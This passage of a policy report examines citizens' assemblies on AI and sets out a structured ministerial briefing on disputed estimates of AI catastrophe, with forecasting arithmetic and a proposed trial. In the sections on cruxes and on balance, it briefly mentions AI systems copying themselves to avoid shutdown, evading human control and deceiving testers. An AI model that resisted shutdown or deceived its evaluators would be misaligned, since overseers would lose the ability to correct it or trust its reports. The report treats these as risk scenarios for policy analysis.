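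These organisers skipped an opening lecture on AI and its challenges because it would have set a "framework", and started from what members thought and felt. The members chose the themes, and the speakers responded to them. But the demonstrations of 15 AI applications on the first afternoon, in areas such as health, defence and job placement, also set a framework. Microsoft employees were among the guest speakers and consulted experts, and another sat on the seven-person oversight committee.

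Members completed the same questionnaire at the start and the end. They rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| AI will have a major impact on my daily life | 4.5 | 4.6 |

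The Belgian report presents these figures as proof that citizens' panels transform people. There was no control group, but news alone seems unlikely to have caused such a large fall, from 2.9 to 1.5 in two months. The questionnaire could not show whether the members were right to worry less about jobs.

The agreed text warns of lower pay, rising unemployment and a threat to many professions, and cites an estimate that 7% of jobs will disappear. A minister who read only the text would not guess that the members who approved it had, on average, almost fully rejected the statement that AI threatens employment. Perhaps they thought these dangers were manageable if governments acted.

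Both panels became more favourable to AI after hearing mostly from people who build, study or promote it. The audience at Harvard, who heard Nate Soares argue that AI could kill everyone, moved the other way. This is weak evidence because the questions and participants were different, but it is what one would expect if the choice of speakers mattered a great deal.

### What members learn and how far they follow the experts

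Neither panel tested its members' knowledge. The nearest evidence comes from Meta's deliberative poll on chatbots, whose participants scored somewhat better on factual questions afterwards. Assemblies last longer, so their members might learn more, but they also cover more topics. One Belgian member said that the panel knew too little about economics to treat it as a separate theme, and another abstained from a vote because he had been able to take so little part in the debate.

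The longer record of climate assemblies suggests that members do not simply repeat what experts tell them. Many economists consider a carbon tax the cheapest way to cut emissions, yet the French convention declined to propose one. There had been mass protests against a fuel tax a year earlier, and members may have thought a new tax unfair or bound to fail. As the government had asked, they were weighing values and politics as well as evidence.

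Members have much less knowledge of their own to rely on when the question is purely factual. Anyone can judge whether a fuel tax would be hard on a rural commuter, but few people can check a witness's claim that AI systems will soon be able to evade human control. Witnesses therefore probably have more influence on a question like that than they did in France. Organisers could measure some of this influence by asking each member privately, before the first witness speaks, which issues matter most, and printing those answers next to the final list.

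### Catastrophic AI risk and Ireland's proposed assembly

The Swiss survey suggests that the public would be willing to discuss catastrophic AI risk. About 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. When respondents could choose up to two priorities for AI policy, 40% chose preventing uncontrolled AI, according to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. In its preamble, the assembly asks for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own, but none of its 20 proposals deals with losing control of them. The 40 members may have cared less about loss of control than the other respondents, or they may have dropped it when they cut the list to five issues. The topic is also missing from the report's summary of the opening presentations.

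The Belgian panel's nine messages covered subjects such as work, deepfakes and global agreements, and none was devoted to catastrophe. In September 2026, an assembly on the most dangerous systems was still only a proposal. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a global assembly independent of governments and AI companies. They argue that companies and countries would prefer to slow down together but each fears that the others will race ahead. Independent evaluators could check whether a company kept to an agreed pace, but rivals might not trust evaluators the company had engaged, so Landemore and Tang also want a witness every side trusts. That role would justify the assembly even if its members knew no more about the risk than anyone else.

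Ireland has used assemblies on several divisive subjects and may hold one on AI. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that a parliamentary committee called for an assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology in December 2025, as one of 85 recommendations. The committee repeated the call in June 2026. Its vice chair, James Geoghegan, said in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the assembly's members would consider how the country should deal with the transformation that AI will bring, a question that presupposes a transformation.

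The prime minister explained in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025) that an Irish citizens' assembly needs resolutions from both houses of parliament. In October 2026 the government announced a forum on AI's effects at work instead of an assembly, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about 'displacement' in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). On 3 November, Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly, according to The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers 'AI dividend tax credit' for businesses* (2026).

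### What politicians make of the results

Many politicians know little about assemblies. Carnegie UK, a charity, commissioned a poll of 100 members of the UK Parliament and 103 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures in late 2025. Of the MPs, 31% had never heard of deliberative democracy and 36% would not consider taking part in it, according to Newswav's *More than a third of MPs polled would not take part*. Carnegie UK's *Elected members are a problem and a solution for deliberative democracy* notes that the respondents were on the polling company's standing panel, so an interest in the subject did not determine who answered.

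Carnegie UK's *Poll reveals politicians' attitudes toward initiatives like citizens' juries* (2026) reports that 64% of MPs had worked with a citizens' assembly or something similar, or would consider it. But 45% worried that such bodies could duplicate their own work, and many politicians doubted that governments and parliaments had the capacity to act on the recommendations.

Ramis-Moyano and colleagues asked 716 politicians in France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland which of several hypothetical assemblies they would fund, varying the assemblies' features at random. The politicians cared more about who took part than about whether the recommendations would be binding. They preferred assemblies in which politicians sat alongside citizens and organised groups.

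Assemblies that mix politicians with citizens might improve the calibration of a politician's beliefs more than a report would, because the politician would hear the witnesses in person. Ireland used this model for a constitutional convention in 2012. But experiments with bomber crews showed that rank affects whose information a group uses, and citizens may defer to the politician because most will know that the politician has more experience of debate.

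These two surveys measured attitudes to assemblies and did not test whether a report had made anyone's factual beliefs more accurate. The experiment that showed Tanzanian professionals the results of a deliberative poll did not test this either, because it asked them what the government should do.

Studies of Oregon voters provide better evidence that a small panel can inform people who weren't on it. Since 2010, panels of Oregon residents have examined some of the measures on the state ballot and written a short statement on each for the official voters' pamphlet, partly to counter misinformation. *The Impacts of Democratic Innovations* covers survey experiments that used 39 factual claims to compare people who had seen a statement with people who had not. Research on the Oregon panels has generally found that readers become better informed. Each panel spends days checking claims about one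 measure, a much narrower job than producing a national vision for AI.

### Legitimacy and borrowed authority

Xiyue argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, but poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secrecy. Responding to an emergency falls between the two. An assembly is too slow to choose the response, but it could set limits in advance, such as when a minister may order a data centre to shut down, and review afterwards whether officials kept to them.

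In citizens' assemblies and juries, as in deliberative polls, experts estimate the chance of an accident and citizens decide what chance is acceptable. This division is hard to keep to in practice, because citizens deciding how much risk to accept will also form a view of how large it is.

An assembly can make a decision seem fairer to the rest of the public. In an experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland, Germann et al. (2022), in *Scaling up*, found that this benefit was largely limited to cases where the authorities followed the recommendations, and that it came mainly from people with little trust in politics. In another experiment with 1,308 people, Germann, in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, found that even a slightly unrepresentative membership substantially reduced the benefit and a very unrepresentative one could eliminate it. This raises doubts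 about assemblies whose members come from the small share of invited people who volunteer, which was 2.5% in Switzerland.

Critics object that this legitimacy also extends to choices the citizens never made. A government that picks the question and the witnesses can present the result as the considered judgement of ordinary people. Readers may not take this into account. In a Finnish experiment about a real climate jury, reading the jury's recommendations and reasons increased trust in it, but reading how the organisers had designed the process made no difference.

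Someone has to choose the question however a minister is informed, and an expert panel's choices are often harder for outsiders to see than a citizens' assembly's. The Danish model addressed this by letting the citizens' panel write its own questions and help choose the experts. A sponsor who is unwilling to do that can still attach a page to the report stating who wrote the remit, which witnesses the organisers considered and rejected, and how members answered in private before and after deliberating.

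## A worked briefing on a disputed AI risk estimate

Suppose a minister has 45 minutes and asks how likely an AI catastrophe is. The minister may already have a number in mind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, AI safety researcher Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Irving gives no date in that sentence, and the minister cannot learn from one person's estimate how many other specialists would agree.

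The adviser preparing the briefing has two better-documented figures, from the 2023 collaboration between people who disagreed about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median probability given for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned. Ministers like a single answer, so the adviser will be tempted to combine the two figures.

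### Why one number hides the dispute

The arithmetic mean is (0.12% + 20%) / 2, or about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds is √(0.0012 × 0.25) = 0.0173, or a probability of about 1.7%. The first estimate is about six times the second.

Choosing a rule here also means choosing between the two groups' views. By the end of the project, the sceptics' individual estimates ran from 0.0001% to 2% and the concerned group's from 2.4% to 55%, so 1.7% falls only within the sceptics' range and 10% only within the concerned group's.

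The mean also depends on how many people are recruited from each camp. The organisers recruited eleven for each. With three concerned participants for every sceptic, the weighted average of the same two figures would be 15%, and with the ratio reversed it would be 5%.

Two advisers who both said 10% would also average 10%. But research that might settle the question is worth more to the minister when the advisers disagree by a factor of more than a hundred, because finding out which of them is closer to the truth could greatly change the estimate.

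The mean of 10% is the right estimate only for a minister who thinks each camp is equally likely to be right. A minister who gives the sceptics a 90% chance of being right should say 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.1%, and one who gives them 99% should say 0.3%. Most of each total comes from the chance that the concerned camp is right, so it is more useful to ask the minister about that chance directly than to set it at 50% by averaging the estimates before the meeting.

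### Why the five-year figures need their own page

The adviser may also have the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. A minister who saw this result next to the 10% average could think two separate studies had confirmed each other.

The two figures describe different events. A cyberattack in 2028 that cost more than $100 billion would count in the Delphi but fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Human extinction in 2070 would count in the estimates for 2100 but come decades too late for the Delphi. Since neither event includes the other, neither probability sets an upper or lower limit on the other, and converting one into the other requires a new forecast. Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes to the definitions of the harm levels could move individual risks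 above or below 10%.

Even a smaller change of threshold affects the estimates. Participants in the 2023 collaboration also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe, while the concerned group's was 32%, only 1.6 times theirs. The adviser can put both questions on one sheet because the same people answered both and both run to 2100. The adviser should put the Delphi on a separate page with its own definition at the top.

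### What the minister should watch

The minister can keep track of a crux after the meeting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's example, a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% sees a 20% chance that an event will happen by 2030 that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen by then, their estimate would rise to 29.7%.

These figures imply that the person gives the event a 5% chance of happening in a world heading for catastrophe (0.2 × 0.062 / 0.25) and a 25% chance in a world that is not (0.2 × 0.938 / 0.75). Seeing it would therefore be five-to-one evidence of safety. Not seeing it would be only weak evidence of danger, because the event probably wouldn't happen in either kind of world.

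The Forecasting Research Institute gives matching figures for a sceptic who starts at 1%:

| | Estimate now | Chance of the event | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

Suppose these are two independent events and each person cares only about their own. There is a 4% chance that both happen, which would leave the two estimates less than a factor of two apart. There is a 64% chance that neither happens, in which case the concerned person's estimate would be about 72 times the sceptic's, compared with 25 times now. The minister should therefore not postpone a decision in the hope that the experts will soon agree.

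The minister can use real cruxes to decide which reports to read. One was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics' median probability for this was only 1%, but their median estimate of catastrophe was 1% if it happened and 0.1% if it didn't. For each crux, the minister's office could name an official to check whether the event has happened and set a date for doing so. All these forecasts date from spring 2023, so the adviser must first find out whether any of the events has already happened.

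### The 45 minutes

No one has tested this sequence as a whole. The last column shows the best evidence for each step and whether it comes from officials, other people or inference.

| Minutes | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Private first estimate | Tested on others, in groups; inferred for one minister |
| 3–5 | Notice about overconfidence | Tested on officials, with a general quiz; inferred for AI catastrophe |
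| 5–12 | Definitions, and ranges by camp | Effect of ranges on trust tested on others; better understanding inferred |
| 12–26 | Strongest case from each side | Tested on others for framing; inferred for accuracy |
| 26–34 | Cruxes and questions | Inferred |
| 34–37 | Private second estimate | Tested on others, in expert panels |
| 37–45 | Decisions, and questions to score later | Inferred |

The minister begins by estimating the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and writes it down both as a percentage and as "1 in X", with the lowest and highest figures that seem plausible. Everyone else in the room does the same without talking. The minister should keep the paper, because a minister who fears a leak may write down a politically safe estimate.

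The notice then shows how overconfident other officials have been. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. The officials were even more overconfident about forecasts than about facts, though this may be because the forecasts were harder. The notice should invite the minister to widen the range around the estimate rather than move the estimate itself towards 50%, which could make a small probability much less accurate.

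The next part of the briefing is a single sheet that defines existential catastrophe, gives each camp's median and range, and lists how the participants were chosen by the organisers and when they answered. It also gives the figures as odds, since "1 in 830" and "1 in 5" are easier to compare than 0.12% and 20%.

Two specialists then speak for seven minutes each, and a coin toss decides who goes first. Each presents their own view. The sceptic might argue that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, that killing everyone is extremely difficult, and that the case for danger rests mostly on theory. The concerned specialist might reply that AI is improving faster than most people expected, that nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably pursue the right goals, and that competition gives companies a reason to hurry.

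The speakers can summarise each other's positions, exchange the summaries the day before and correct any misrepresentation. This is reasonable to ask, because participants in the 2023 project could summarise the other side well. The exchange may also uncover common ground. In that project, sceptics were much more likely than concerned participants to say that a danger this large deserves caution even if it is unlikely.

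Parliaments already hear opposing witnesses in quick succession. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a hearing in October 2026 at which former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had made them leave. The committee immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. But nobody measured the members' beliefs before and after the hearing, and companies defending their own conduct are not independent sceptics.

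After the two cases, each specialist names the event that would most change their estimate if it happened by 2030. They say how likely it is, and what they would believe if it happened and if it didn't. The minister spends the rest of the eight minutes asking questions.

The second estimate uses the same form as the first, with an extra line for any fact that changed the minister's mind. It is fine for the number to stay the same. Confidence needs a separate question because it can grow without any change in the estimate. Kestin and Soares found that confidence rose at the Harvard talk even among people whose risk estimates didn't change. If the minister's range has narrowed but the extra line is blank, the adviser should ask why.

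### Questions to score later

Before leaving, the minister gives probabilities for about ten statements that will prove true or false within a year or two. Some statements can come from existing surveys, so that the minister can compare their own probabilities with a panel's. For example, in a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028.

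The wording has to be exact. In June 2026, soon after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that such forecasts can be scored within a year. The median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Epoch AI suggests that some forecasters had expected companies to hesitate to publish high scores. Statements for a minister should therefore depend on results that someone is sure to publish.

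Ten answers are enough to give a minister useful feedback but too few to judge the minister's calibration. A perfectly calibrated person who gives ten answers with 80% confidence will still get six or fewer right about one time in eight. A good score would also be weak evidence about the estimate for 2100.

### Where panels and the public come in

Expert elicitation has to happen before the minister asks, because a panel takes weeks or months to produce the ranges on the sheet and the conditional estimates for the cruxes. A ministry could commission a panel each year and ask its members to update the few most important answers whenever a major result appears.

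The results of public deliberation belong in the last eight minutes, when the minister considers what to do. A citizens' assembly or deliberative poll can show what delay or expense people would accept in return for a lower risk. If the adviser presented the public's views before the second estimate, the minister might count the same experts' warnings twice.

### If only ten minutes remain

Ministers often have less time for a meeting than planned. With ten minutes, the adviser could allow one for the first estimate, one for the notice, three for the sheet, two for each specialist and one for the second estimate. The adviser could then cut the cruxes to two lines at the bottom of the sheet and email the minister the statements for later scoring. Discussing what to do would need another meeting.

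Even when time is short, the adviser should include both specialists and present their two ranges rather than an average. A ten-minute meeting with one speaker is an ordinary short briefing, and its effect depends largely on the speaker. If only one specialist can come, the adviser can read out a summary written by the other.

### Speed, balance and delay

One objection is that this format is too slow, because someone has to find two good speakers and keep the sheet up to date. The meeting itself takes no longer than the one the minister had already agreed to. The format is also wrong for an emergency. A minister who learns that an AI system is attacking a hospital's computers needs to know what is happening and who can stop it before discussing the risk by 2100.

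A more serious worry is that giving the two camps equal time may mislead readers into thinking that specialists are evenly divided, or that the truth lies halfway between the camps. The 2023 project cannot support either conclusion, because its organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. The sheet should include this caveat and add a broader group for comparison. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares used as a benchmark, 1,321 people estimated the chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no date in the question. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Many researchers therefore fall between the two camps.

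Equal time is also wrong for questions that evidence has settled. If testers have published a record of a model deceiving them, the adviser should state the deception as fact and let the speakers argue about its importance. But no comparable record shows which camp is right about 2100, so an adviser who gave one camp less time would be deciding the question the minister asked.

The third objection is that a minister who has spent 45 minutes hearing about uncertainty may conclude that nothing can be done until the experts agree. Irving's title warns that the answers may come too late. Governments already plan for uncertain disasters in other fields. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues that it should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

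Even the sceptics' figure can justify action. Suppose a safety rule would cut a 0.12% risk by a tenth, or 0.012 percentage points (about 1 in 8,300). If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that reduction is equivalent on average to saving almost a million lives. The calculation doesn't prove that the minister should adopt the rule, which might not work or might delay medicines that would save more people, but it does show that the chance that the sceptics are right is not a sufficient reason to wait.

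The minister therefore spends the last eight minutes on two decisions. The first is which measures seem worthwhile under both camps' estimates, such as better incident reporting. The second is what to do about measures that only one camp's estimate would justify. For these, the minister chooses an event that would trigger them and a date to review the decision if the event has not happened. Without a review date, a minister could describe any delay as prudent.

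### A trial against an ordinary briefing

No country has enough ministers for a trial, so the participants would have to be officials. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, ran similar experiments on politicians, randomising both staff briefings and group deliberation among legislators in a US state. On average, information increased support for bills by reducing legislators' uncertainty, and deliberation appeared to make the coalitions behind bills less partisan. The experiments measured positions on bills, so they cannot show whether the legislators' beliefs became more accurate.

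The new trial would randomly assign each official to the structured briefing or an ordinary one of the same length. In the ordinary briefing, a single specialist could present a neutral document and take questions. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, would be a fair choice because it introduces the risks and notes continuing disagreement about how likely they are. Both groups should receive the same facts about current AI systems, so that neither has an advantage on the test.

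The main outcome would be accuracy, measured by the Brier score on 30 to 40 statements about AI, some about present facts and others about events in the coming year. The researchers should report calibration and discrimination separately, because participants could improve their scores just by becoming more cautious.

For confidence, they would compare how sure officials were on average with how often they were right.

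To measure framing effects, the researchers would ask a random half of each group for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the other half for the chance that the world reaches 2100 without one. The two average answers should add up to 100%, and the group whose total is closer to that was less affected by the framing. The researchers should repeat all the tests after three months, since the effects of a conversation can fade.

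The number of participants depends on the size of the difference the trial needs to detect. Officials who read the two-minute notice had Brier scores 0.017 better than those who did not, which is a sensible starting point. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is:

*n* ≈ 16 × variance / (difference)²

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² = 15.7, rounded up, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. If officials' scores had a standard deviation of 0.08, the trial would need 16 × 0.0064 / 0.000289, or about 354 people in each group. But *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports a standard deviation of 0.066 among officials who did not see the notice, which reduces the number to about 241.

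That is probably still too optimistic. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, advise treating published effects as upper limits, because studies that happen to find large effects are more likely to be published. They note that two active forms of teaching usually differ by only 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. A difference of 0.017 is 0.26 standard deviations, near the top of that range.

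| Assumptions | People per group |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.08, difference 0.017 | 354 |
| Standard deviation 0.066, difference 0.017 | 241 |
| The same, but officials attend in groups of ten | 350 |
| Standard deviation 0.066, difference 0.0085 | 965 |

People who attend the same session hear the same speakers and questions, so their scores are not fully independent. To adjust for this in the third row, Naqvi and colleagues multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number of people in each session and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how similar scores are within a session. With ten people per session and an assumed ICC of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45.

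Some people will also drop out. At Harvard, 40 of the 129 people who completed the first survey did not complete the second. Giving each official fewer statements would make individual scores noisier, which would further increase the number of people needed. Detecting a difference between the two groups in susceptibility to framing would take about four times as many people as detecting a difference of the same size in their average answers.

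A third group should receive the ordinary briefing plus the two-minute notice. With 241 people in each group, the trial would need 723 officials, fewer than the 1,332 who took part in the original test of the notice. If the third group did as well as the group given the full structured briefing, ministries could get the same accuracy by adding one page to the briefings they already give.
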